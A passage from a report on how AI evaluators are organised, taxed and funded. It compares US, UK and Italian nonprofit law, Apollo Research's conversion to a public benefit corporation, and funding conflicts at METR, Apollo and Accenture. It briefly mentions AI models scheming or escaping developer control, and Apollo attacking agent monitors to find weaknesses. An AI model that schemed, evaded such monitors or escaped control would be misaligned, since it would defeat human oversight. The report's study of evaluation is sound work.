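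| Confidential contracts a year | Fees | Share of total revenue (limit 30%) | Share of total costs (limit 66%) | Within the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3 million | 23% | 25% | Yes |
| 2 | €6 million | 38% | 43% | Yes, on costs |
| 3 | €9 million | 47% | 56% | Yes, on costs |
| 4 | €12 million | 55% | 67% | No |

The word "secondary" is rather misleading. An Italian evaluator could earn almost half its income from confidential tests and remain an ETS, while an American evaluator with the same finances would seriously risk losing its tax exemption. The Italian rule is clearer, however, about how much of this income is allowed.

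Under the decree, total costs include a notional wage for regular volunteers and the normal value of goods or services that the ETS gives away, which makes the 66% limit easier to meet. The calculation excludes income and costs from seconding staff to other organizations, so an evaluator that formally seconded a researcher to a developer as an embedded evaluator, and charged for the salary, might be able to leave that payment out.

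### When Italy treats an activity as commercial

An ETS that stays within the limits on secondary activities may still owe tax on the income. The tax rules are in article 79 of the Code and, unlike the American and British rules, depend partly on the price. A general-interest activity is non-commercial if the ETS provides it free or charges no more than its actual costs. Those costs include overheads, interest and taxes, but not the notional value of volunteers' time.

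The ETS may also make a small profit. An activity remains non-commercial if its revenue exceeds its costs by no more than 6%, for up to three tax years in a row. *Circolare N. 1/E* gives the example of an ETS whose activity makes profits of 1%, 2% and 3% in its first three years. If the activity makes a 5% profit in the fourth year, it becomes commercial. It remains commercial in the fifth year with a 2.5% profit, and becomes non-commercial again only when it breaks even or makes a loss.

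Suppose the evaluator agreed with the developer to publish the test, so that it counted as a general-interest activity. The evaluator could charge up to €2.65 million, 6% above its cost of €2.5 million. A fee of €3 million would be 20% above cost, so the test would be commercial if the tax office assessed the test on its own.

The tax office might not compare fees and costs for the paid tests alone. The circular allows an ETS to combine similar general-interest activities for this comparison, for instance if they share staff, premises and costs. The evaluator could argue that its published tests are all one activity, whether a developer or a donor pays for them. It would then compare €3 million in fees with total costs of up to €12 million, because ordinary donations are not fees. This reading seems natural if the evaluator's researchers move between projects, but keeping separate accounts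 for the paid tests would weaken the argument.

Research can also avoid the cost test altogether. Article 79 treats scientific research of particular social interest as non-commercial, whatever the margin, if three conditions hold:

- Research of this kind is the organization's main purpose.
- The organization reinvests all profits in research and in distributing the results free of charge.
- No other private party has preferential access to its research capacity or its results.

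The last condition is hard to meet in pre-release testing. A developer that pays for a test usually expects the evaluator's staff to start on an agreed date and expects to see the results before anyone else. Both could count as preferential access, even if the evaluator later published everything, and a confidential test would clearly fail the condition. The evaluator would have a better case if it offered every developer the same terms and chose its own order of work.

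The confidential test is a secondary activity, so it is taxed under the ordinary rules for business income. At the standard corporate rate of 24%, the evaluator would owe €120,000 on its €500,000 profit, before regional tax. A non-commercial ETS can instead choose a flat-rate scheme, which taxes an assumed profit of 7% on the first €130,000 of revenue from services, 10% on the next €170,000 and 17% on the rest. If the percentages apply band by band, the assumed profit on €3 million would be about €485,000 and the tax about €116,000. The scheme would therefore save the evaluator only about €4,000 on this contract, but it would save more on one with a higher margin.

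An entire ETS becomes a commercial entity for tax purposes if its business income exceeds its non-commercial income in the same year. With €10 million of donations, the evaluator would remain non-commercial with three confidential contracts, but a fourth would bring its fees to €12 million. It could still keep its non-commercial status if it provided enough free tests, because article 79 counts their market value as non-commercial income.

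A commercial ETS can remain in the Third Sector register, but the donations it receives count as taxable business income. It can deduct its costs, so an evaluator that spent all its donations would not lose 24% of them to tax. But it could owe a large sum if a donor gave several years' funding at once.

These tax rules took effect on 1 January 2026 for organizations whose tax year is the calendar year, and they first appear in returns filed in 2027, according to NT+ Fisco's *Enc e 770, il 2 novembre il termine per l'invio* (2026). Cantiere terzo settore's *La riforma fiscale per gli Ets dal 1 gennaio 2026* (2025) describes the change from the older criteria, which applied to nonprofits in general. Nobody yet knows how tax inspectors will apply the new rules to a research body with a few very large contracts.

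A new income tax code will replace the 1986 code on 1 January 2027. ANCE Enna's *Nuovo Testo unico delle imposte sui redditi* (2026) describes it as a compilation of existing rules rather than a general reform, so it should not change these results much.

### The same offer under each form

The table shows the tax on the 0.5 million profit, using national taxes only. The PBC is American.

| Legal form | How it does the test | Tax on the profit |
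|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Publishes the results | None |
| 501(c)(3) | Keeps them confidential | $105,000 |
| UK charity | Publishes the results | None |
| UK charity | Keeps them confidential, without a subsidiary | £125,000 |
| UK charity | Keeps them confidential, through a subsidiary that donates its profit | None |
| ETS | Publishes the results and meets the research conditions | None |
| ETS | Keeps them confidential, as a secondary activity | €120,000 |
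| Public body | Either way, if the law allows it to charge | Usually none |
| PBC | Either way | $105,000 |

Tax gives evaluators only a weak reason to refuse confidential tests. The largest tax bill in the table is about 4% of the fee, and an evaluator could add that to its price. In the United States and Italy, a developer that wanted several confidential tests a year would be a bigger problem, because the evaluator could lose its status by doing that much confidential work.

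An evaluator that charged only what a test costs would owe no tax on it in any row, since it would make no profit. In Italy, charging at cost would also make a published test non-commercial without the research exception. A confidential test in the United States would still not count as related work, even at cost. FAR.AI charges developers market rates where it can. That is therefore easier in the United States than in Italy, where an evaluator would need to combine its activities or use the research exception to keep the income free of tax.

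An Italian evaluator also has to be careful about giving discounts to donors. Under article 8 of the Code, an ETS distributes profit indirectly if it sells services to its donors on better than market terms because they are donors. If the developer had donated to the evaluator, a discounted confidential test could break this rule. The rule exempts services that are themselves the organization's general-interest activity, so a published test would be safer.

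### What evaluators can pay their staff

Evaluators need people who could also work for developers. METR has said that hiring is the main constraint on its growth, and that fundraising limits its recruitment because pay at AI companies has risen rapidly. A profitable contract could help an evaluator pay more, but each legal form limits how much it may pay.

In the United States, reasonable pay means roughly what similar organizations would pay for similar work. The comparison can include companies, so an evaluator may use salaries at AI developers as evidence. The rule is strictest for people with substantial influence over the organization, such as its chief executive. An executive who receives too much owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they do not repay it in time. The board can protect itself if members with no stake in the decision approve the salary, base it on data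 about comparable jobs, and record their reasons.

Under Section 4960 of the US tax code, a nonprofit owes a separate 21% tax on pay above $1 million a year. For tax years beginning after 2025, this can apply to any employee; before that, it applied only to the five highest-paid employees and some former ones. If the evaluator paid a researcher $1.5 million, it would owe $105,000, the same as the tax on its confidential contract.

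Britain has no general limit on what a charity may pay its staff, although trustees must be able to show that salaries serve the charity's interests. Stricter rules apply to paying trustees, who are usually unpaid. A charity may pay a trustee for other services under certain conditions, including a written agreement and a reasonable price, but it normally needs specific authority to pay someone for being a trustee or to employ a trustee. The founder of a British evaluator may therefore have to choose between a salary and a vote on the board, while the founder of an American nonprofit can often have both.

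Italy has the most specific limit, capping pay at 40% above the collective agreement. If the agreement set a salary of €50,000, an ETS could pay at most €70,000, which would be too little to recruit an experienced AI researcher. The exception for specialist skills is now wider and, according to *Circolare N. 1/E*, covers skills that an ETS needs for any general-interest activity.

The exception does not mention secondary activities. An evaluator could use it to hire a virologist for published research, even if the virologist also worked on a confidential test, but would have trouble using it for someone hired only to do confidential tests. Directors and other officers have a different limit. Their pay must match their duties and skills and must not exceed what organizations in the same or similar fields pay under the same conditions. It is unclear whether an Italian evaluator could use a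 frontier developer's pay as the comparison.

The non-distribution constraint also prevents nonprofits in all three countries from offering equity to their staff. A nonprofit evaluator could match a developer's salary and still lose a candidate who expected the developer's shares to rise. A PBC can offer shares, which is one reason for an evaluator to become a company.

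## Why would an evaluator become a company?

An evaluator becomes a company mainly to raise money from investors, offer shares to its staff and sell products without risking a tax exemption. It then loses tax-deductible donations and is no longer bound by the rule that keeps a charity's assets in charitable use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, made this change in January 2026.

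### Apollo's change of form

Apollo Research began in London in 2023 with Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, as its fiscal sponsor, which housed the project and received donations for it. In its launch post, Apollo said it planned to leave Rethink Priorities within 6 to 12 months and might become either a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (PBC), depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both sold well and improved safety. Apollo was wary of the incentives that come with paid auditing, and wrote that ideally donors or governments would fund all its work.

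Apollo Research remained under fiscal sponsorship until 20 January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It gave three reasons. Demand for its tests and research was growing quickly, and it doubted that a nonprofit could meet it at scale. It thought safety research was drastically behind what frontier AI requires. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

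Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, makes a fuller argument in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of testing other AI systems, so computing power may become an evaluator's largest expense. He estimates that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, which is one to ten times the invented evaluator's annual budget. He also guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy. He thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay in nonprofits because they have no obvious customers.

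The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first (seed) round of investment. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and three individuals, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. None of the investors is a frontier developer. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted, but its announcement did not give the amount.

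Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit it left behind. It said only that the nonprofit would spend its remaining funds on its mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming or other evaluation work.

### Buying assets from a charity

Because the new company could not simply take the nonprofit's intellectual property, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount.

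The price had to be fair because donors had paid for the research. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave Apollo startup funding, according to the foundation's *Apollo Research*. A charity that sells an asset for less than it is worth gives part of the asset's value to the buyer's owners. This breaks the rules on private benefit and, if the owners are insiders, the ban on distributing profit.

If the hypothetical evaluator sold software and private test questions worth $5 million to its founders' new company for $1 million, the company's shareholders would gain $4 million at the charity's expense. US law taxes such a sale the same way it taxes an excessive salary. If the founders ran the charity and controlled more than 35% of the company's votes, the company could owe 25% of the difference, or $1 million, and another $8 million if it did not correct the sale in time. An independent valuation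 gives the charity's board evidence that the price was fair, just as salary data does for an executive's pay.

British trustees must seek the best terms for their charity, and they generally need special authority to sell to a company one of them owns. In Italy, article 8 of the Third Sector Code treats a sale to founders on better-than-market terms as an indirect distribution of profit.

Even if the company pays a fair price for the charity's assets, the price does not cover everything the charity loses. Researchers can resign from the charity and join the company the next day, and developers who trusted them will probably keep working with them. The assets are also hard to value before anyone has sold a product, and a nonprofit that takes cash gains nothing more if the company later succeeds. OpenAI's nonprofit took shares instead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That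 Mean?* (2025) reported that its stake in the new company would be worth roughly $130 billion.

Founders can avoid the problem by never giving the property to the charity. Luthien (2026), a small AI safety group developing products for coding agents, also changed from a nonprofit to a PBC in 2026. Its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so the nonprofit had none to sell. Luthien had joined Seldon Lab, a startup program that accepts only for-profit companies, while the IRS was still deciding whether donations to Luthien were tax-deductible. It said that grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence. It settled what to do with its existing grants donor by donor.

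### What Delaware law asks of a PBC's directors

Luthien incorporated in Delaware, as most American startups with outside investors do. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only where that also helps the shareholders.

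The statute does not say how much weight each interest should get, and few people can enforce it. Under Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) adds that directors owe no duty to a person merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Neither a government that relied on a misleading evaluation nor someone harmed by the model could sue the directors for neglecting safety. If the evaluator were a charity, a state attorney general could act on the public's behalf.

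The public may not learn how well the company is pursuing its stated benefit. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* that a Delaware PBC must report on its progress only to its shareholders, and only once every two years. Outside certification is optional.

The first court ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. MPower was short of cash and accepted a rescue loan from two funds. The deal let the funds convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round in 2021. Converting would raise their ownership from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders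 sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, the *Revlon* rule requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this rule does not apply to public benefit corporations (PBCs), because it conflicts with their directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. It then dismissed the case under a provision that protects a PBC's directors if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders had complained only about the price, and had not alleged that the directors ignored the other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit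 Corporations* (2026) that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility.

That flexibility would let an evaluator's directors accept $40 million from a more independent buyer over $60 million from a frontier developer, to protect the evaluator's independence. It would also let them sell to the developer, and they would probably be safe from a lawsuit if they had no personal stake and had considered all three interests.

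Shareholders can also abandon PBC status. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to do this. A PBC that wants stronger protection for its mission has to write that protection into its governing documents.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI progress, holds the first mission seat. The board had three seats at the time of the change, which gave Kokotajlo one vote in three. If the board grows to five, the mission director will have one vote in five. Adding the sixth seat would give mission directors two votes in six. A mission director can argue against a decision but cannot block it alone, unless Apollo's governing documents grant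 a veto that it has not announced. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

Luthien's charter also provides for a mission director, whom a separate "guardian" body would elect, but the company has postponed the appointment indefinitely. For now it relies on its founders, who have signed pledges and whose shares carry seven times the usual votes. If all other shares have one vote each, the founders can outvote everyone else with just over an eighth of the shares. This arrangement protects the mission from investors, but it wouldn't stop the founders from abandoning it.

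### What an evaluator gains and loses

An evaluator's clearest gain from becoming a company is easier access to capital. A charity can borrow, but it cannot sell shares in itself, so it has trouble paying for a large project before the income arrives. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also give its researchers shares, and it can sell any lawful product, whether or not the sale serves a charitable purpose.

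A PBC is also not subject to the lobbying limits that come with 501(c)(3) status. Apollo has become more active in Washington since the change. It announced an office there in May 2026, and Hobbhahn later testified before the Senate.

Choosing a PBC over an ordinary company does not seem to deter early investors, though the evidence is limited. A founder of the safety startup Fulcrum Research wrote in a reply to *The case for AGI safety products* that no seed investor had seemed to care that the company was a PBC, and thought the same was true of another startup, Theorem Labs. But investors who are indifferent to the status may also feel little commitment to the public benefit it stands for.

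Becoming a PBC makes donations more expensive for donors. A $5 million gift to a charity costs an American donor $3.25 million if they save 35 cents of tax on each deductible dollar, but the same gift to a PBC costs the full $5 million. The hypothetical evaluator gets most of its income from two donors, so this could matter more than the tax on its profits. A foundation can still pay a PBC to do charitable work, but it has to monitor how the company spends the money. Apollo expected philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and research.

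The evaluator also loses the lock on its assets, so if someone buys the company, the money goes to its shareholders. Venture investors usually need a sale or a stock market listing within about ten years to make their return, and AI developers are among the most likely buyers of an AI testing company.

Investors can also change what the evaluator works on. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways". An evaluator might start by selling safety tests to developers, who then offer more money for tests of general ability or environments for training their models. It might also find that developers are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risks. Hobbhahn also worries about motivated reasoning, since people can defend almost any profitable detour as a way to do more for safety later. A contributor to the discussion of *AI safety needs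 startups*, who favours for-profit companies, concedes that people in AI safety have a very bad record of sticking to their principles.

### How Underwriters Laboratories kept control

An evaluator can raise money from investors without giving them control. Underwriters Laboratories eventually moved its testing into a company but kept a nonprofit in charge. Its earlier loss in a tax case had led Congress to exempt public-safety testing from tax.

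According to UL Solutions, a for-profit subsidiary, its nonprofit parent transferred testing, inspection and certification work to it in 2012. In 2021 the parent moved its work on safety standards to a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, and kept the scientific research. UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* also describes the second nonprofit as an advocacy organization.

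UL Solutions went public in April 2024 in an offering worth $1.08 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised on it. The nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold another 20 million shares at $49 that September. In December 2025, UL Solutions (2025) announced that the nonprofit was selling 12.5 million more at $78. The two later sales raised about $1.96 billion before fees, all of which went to the nonprofit because the company issued no new shares.

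The nonprofit still controls UL Solutions because each of its shares carries ten votes. A later company prospectus put the nonprofit's voting power at 94.3%, which would require only about 62% of the shares. As far as Apollo has disclosed, its nonprofit received a single payment, but no votes in the new company and no share of its future profits.

A young evaluator might find the UL arrangement hard to copy. UL Solutions had a large, established business when it offered investors shares with little power, while a startup has to accept more of its investors' terms. Nonprofit control also does not guarantee an outside check on the company. James M. Shannon chairs both UL Solutions and the nonprofit that controls it (UL Solutions, *James M. Shannon, Chairman of the Board of Directors*), and the nonprofit benefits when UL Solutions makes more money from the manufacturers it tests.

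### Selling monitors to the companies it tests

Apollo Research's main product creates a conflict of interest that a pure testing organization would not have. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, a tool that supervises AI coding agents, blocks dangerous actions and helps customers analyze failures. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes tools intended for both the developers and the users of AI agents. Apollo later wrote in a recruitment notice that many organizations were using Watcher.

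If a frontier developer bought Watcher, Apollo could lose a customer by publishing a harsh evaluation of that developer's model. Apollo could also be biased toward harshness. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own monitors for coding agents, and Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports that Apollo attacked both monitors in 2026 to find their weaknesses. Apollo could exaggerate those weaknesses to make its own product look better, or use what it learned in confidence to improve that product. More generally, a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents benefits when people worry about them.

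None of this shows that Apollo's evaluations are biased. Apollo has continued to test frontier models. About two weeks after it announced the change, it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. One refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that Apollo was not giving developers assessments simply because they wanted them. Nonprofits also face such pressure. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators in general hold back from criticizing developers for fear of losing access to their models.

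Apollo Research published details of its conflict-of-interest policy in November 2025, two months before it became a company. Apollo does not let its pay depend on an evaluation's results, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in the developer being evaluated. Outside its evaluation contracts, it refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates.

These rules leave a gap, because a subscription to Watcher is neither a grant nor an investment. The recusal rule covers someone who owns shares in the developer but does not clearly cover someone who owns shares in Apollo, even though those shares could gain value from a large sale to that developer. Apollo said it was building a separate product arm, which should help, but its monitoring researchers and product developers work in two subteams that "feed into each other". This exchange probably improves Watcher but makes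 the separation less convincing to outsiders.

Older testing companies sometimes deal with this conflict by refusing to sell other services to customers they assess. UL Solutions says it cannot consult for customers whose medical devices it assesses under certain European, British and international schemes. Apollo could similarly refuse to sell Watcher to any developer whose models it evaluates. It would lose a few very large potential customers, but it could still sell to the many companies that use those developers' agents.

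## How do funders influence evaluators?

Funders influence evaluators mainly through the power to stop paying. A developer can hire someone else for its next test, a donor can end a grant, and a government can cut a budget. An evaluator's legal form does little to prevent this, because charities and companies may both accept or refuse developers' money. Legal form has more effect on how many donors an evaluator needs and how much the public can learn about those donors.

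### Refusing developers' money or charging them

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on money from AI companies. METR takes none, and also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its rule on employees used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR would accept their gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The old rule would have let the hypothetical evaluator take almost $5 million a year from people who work for the companies it tests, while the present rule would bar all of it.

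METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Because developers don't pay METR, they can't withhold payment over a report they dislike.

However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models. Free use of a model during a test of that model is hard to object to, since a financial auditor doesn't pay to enter the client's warehouse. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy those tokens, so they resemble a donation in kind. If the invented evaluator used $1.5 million worth of free tokens a year, replacing them would take 15% of its budget. Barnes herself listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

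A developer can also shape a report without giving the evaluator anything of value. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe which redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A ban on developers' money would not prevent such redactions, because Anthropic's power to make them came from the access agreement.

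METR's stated rule also does not cover people who own shares in a developer without working there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR, and the fund's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. This shows how hard it is to find large donors who care about AI risk and have no stake in the industry, though it is not evidence that METR favours Anthropic.

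Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay fair market value. It wants evaluation to follow the model of larger, established industries, but is open to other ways of paying once the field is more mature. The policy has merit because the developer pays for checking a risk it creates, and donors can spend their money on research that no company would buy. FAR.AI's complaint that free testing subsidizes private firms also applies to METR's policy.

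Apollo's rules bar results-based pay and other grants from the companies it evaluates, so a developer can't reward a favourable report with a bonus or a donation, but it can still offer another contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors can come to rely on regular work from a single AI company. They cite research finding that such incentives bias financial auditors toward the results managers want. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

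Suppose the hypothetical evaluator hired testers to carry out the developer's 3 million contract. If the developer did not renew it, the evaluator would lose 23% of its income and might have to lay those testers off. Its managers would know this while writing the report, even if the fee for that report was fixed in advance.

METR's policy protects better against this pressure, but it works only for an evaluator that can attract large donations. A 501(c)(3) can choose either policy, but a PBC would find METR's harder to follow because its donors get no tax deduction.

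### Influence from donors

Donors can steer an evaluator too, usually by choosing which work to fund. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo for general support, which left Apollo free to decide how to spend it. METR, by contrast, told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A donor who funded only one of these lines would have a large say in what METR studied but not in its findings.

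Funders have the most influence when an evaluator has few donors. If two people each gave $4 million to a hypothetical evaluator with a $10 million budget, either could force it to shrink by 40% by withdrawing. Neither would need to threaten to do so, because the staff could guess which projects might upset them.

### The public support test

American tax law uses the public support test to discourage charities from depending on a few donors. Most charities rely on this test to avoid being classified as private foundations. A charity passes if at least one third of its support over five years comes from the general public, governments or other publicly supported charities. Each private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The test treats a donor, their close family and any company they largely own as one donor.

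Suppose the evaluator received $50 million over five years. Two donors gave $40 million of it, and ten others gave $1 million each. The 2% limit is $1 million, so each of the twelve donors counts for $1 million:

(2 × $1 million + 10 × $1 million) ÷ $50 million = 24%

The two large donors supplied 80% of the money but add only 4 percentage points to the result. The result is below one third, and another large private donor would lower it slightly. The table shows the effect of the evaluator raising $7 million more over the same five years, which would lift the limit to $1.14 million per donor.

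| Source of the extra $7 million | Public support |
|---|---|
| One new private donor | 23.5% |
| Seven new private donors giving $1 million each | 33.8% |
| A grant from a US government agency | 33.8% |
| A grant from a publicly supported charity | 33.8% |

Grants from American governments and publicly supported charities count in full because that money already comes from many people. But if a donor gives $7 million to a charity on the understanding that it will pass the money to the evaluator, the IRS treats the gift as coming from the donor, so the limit still applies.

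The test treats fees differently because it ignores income from charitable work, so a paid evaluation with published results would leave the evaluator at 24%. A charity that relies mainly on such fees can use a second version of the test, which counts each payer's fees up to $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater. If one company paid a $3 million fee in a year with $13 million of support, only $130,000 of it would count.

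An evaluator with 24% public support can still avoid becoming a private foundation. An organization with at least 10% public support can qualify as a public charity if it keeps trying to attract new public or government funding and its other circumstances are favourable. The IRS considers how close its public support is to one third and whether its board represents the public or only a few donors. An evaluator with a serious fundraising program and an independent board would have a good case. It would also have time to improve, because a charity loses its status only after it fails the test two years in a row. The IRS does not test a new charity's actual support during its first five years.

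If the evaluator became a private foundation, it would owe a tax of 1.39% on its investment income, which is a small amount for an organization that spends its donations as they arrive. Its individual donors might not lose much either, because an evaluator that does its own research could probably qualify as a "private operating foundation", whose donors can deduct as much as donors to a public charity.

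A private foundation generally may not trade with its large donors or their companies, even at a fair price. If one of the two donors owned more than 35% of a cloud-computing company, the evaluator could not rent servers from it. Other foundations would usually have to monitor how the evaluator spent their grants, which might deter some from giving.

The public support test measures how widely an evaluator spreads its fundraising, which is only loosely related to its independence from developers. An evaluator with fifty donors would pass easily even if they all owned shares in the same developer, while one with two donors unconnected to the industry could fail.

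### What the public can learn about donors

An American public charity must report its large donors to the IRS, but it may remove their names and addresses from the public copy. Readers can usually see that someone gave $20 million, but not who. California used to require charities to send the same list to the state attorney general, until the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2021. Private foundations must name their large donors publicly, so an evaluator that became one by failing the public support test would have to reveal the donors it depends on most.

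| Legal form | What the public can learn about funders | What control a funder may have |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Large gifts, usually without names | May restrict a gift to a purpose and sit on the board |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Large gifts, with names | The same, but with few other dealings allowed |
| UK charity | No general duty to name donors; accounts cover certain gifts from trustees and people connected to them | May restrict a gift and, if the governing document allows, appoint trustees |
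| ETS | Public grants, and a breakdown of public and private money | May appoint some or all directors, depending on the type of body; public authorities and trade associations may not control it |
| Public body | Its public budget | Ministers and legislatures set its budget and mandate |
| PBC | Usually nothing about private investors | Investors may buy a controlling share |

Italy requires the most detail about public money. An ETS must publish the public grants and payments it receives if they total at least €10,000 in a year. Because the hypothetical evaluator's income is above €1 million, it would also have to publish an annual social report that separates public from private funding, though the report need not name every private donor.

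Evaluators can publish more about their funding than the law requires. METR names many of its donors on its funding page but doesn't give amounts there. Apollo named its investors but not the amounts. To judge an evaluator's independence, a reader needs to know who its funders are and what share of its income each provides. Of the legal forms in the table, only a US private foundation guarantees that both are disclosed for private funders.

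### What control a donor may have

In all three countries, a donor can legally decide what a gift is for. If a donor gave the evaluator $4 million for research on biological misuse, the evaluator could not spend it on cybersecurity without permission. The donor could also ask for progress reports and pay in instalments.

A donor may not pay for a particular finding, and an evaluator that let a donor dictate its findings would struggle to show that its research served the public. In the United States, a donor who keeps control of the money after giving it can lose the tax deduction, and a donor who gets a service in return can deduct only the part of the gift that exceeds the service's value. A developer therefore could not make its $3 million fee a charitable gift by calling it a donation.

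Donors can have considerable power over a nonprofit's board. American law allows a donor to chair it. In Britain, a charity's governing document may let a donor appoint trustees, but those trustees must make their own decisions in the charity's interests. A frontier developer could therefore set up a charity that evaluates AI models and choose who runs it. The charity would still have to serve the public, and any private benefit to the developer would have to be incidental, but nonprofit status alone would not make the charity independent.

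Italy, unusually, does not allow a body to be an ETS if a public authority, a political party or a trade association controls it. The rule does not mention ordinary companies, so a single developer could control an evaluator that is an ETS, but an association of developers could not.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The largest known sum for outside evaluation comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

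That totals at least $400 million a year, or forty times the hypothetical evaluator's budget. The announcement did not specify how much of Anthropic's $1 billion Accenture would receive in fees.

Accenture already did a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models, and a joint product for companies' technology chiefs. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

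These ties create a different conflict of interest from a small evaluator's. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's fees, it would add about $200 million a year to a business with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the evaluation contract far more easily than the invented evaluator could survive losing its 3 million. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so its own sales could suffer if its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude.

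The relationship also gives Accenture some bargaining power, since Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That seems reasonable for faults that appear in ordinary office work, but this knowledge is less obviously useful for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control.

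According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better than paying an evaluator directly, but that it was paying Accenture itself because neither source existed yet. Its announcement also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Until such standards exist, the company that pays for the evaluation also has a lot of influence over what the evaluators may do.

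A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to meet the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder to judge because Accenture uses Claude Code heavily, and tens of thousands of its programmers may rely on this tool made by the company it is evaluating.

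The same update announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from both Accenture, which it pays, and METR, which refuses its money. If the two teams examined the same models with the same access, comparing their reports would provide some of the best evidence yet on whether payment affects findings. Differences in expertise and Anthropic's power to redact would complicate the comparison.

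### Pooled funds

A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, that came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they considered close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Contributions would rise as companies spent more on AI, and philanthropists could also contribute.

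In outline, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, would bring the first members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set the qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and choose and pay an assessor for each job. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

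Under this arrangement, an evaluator that criticized a developer's model would be less likely to lose work, because the developer could not take away its next job. The fund might even prefer evaluators with a record of finding real problems.

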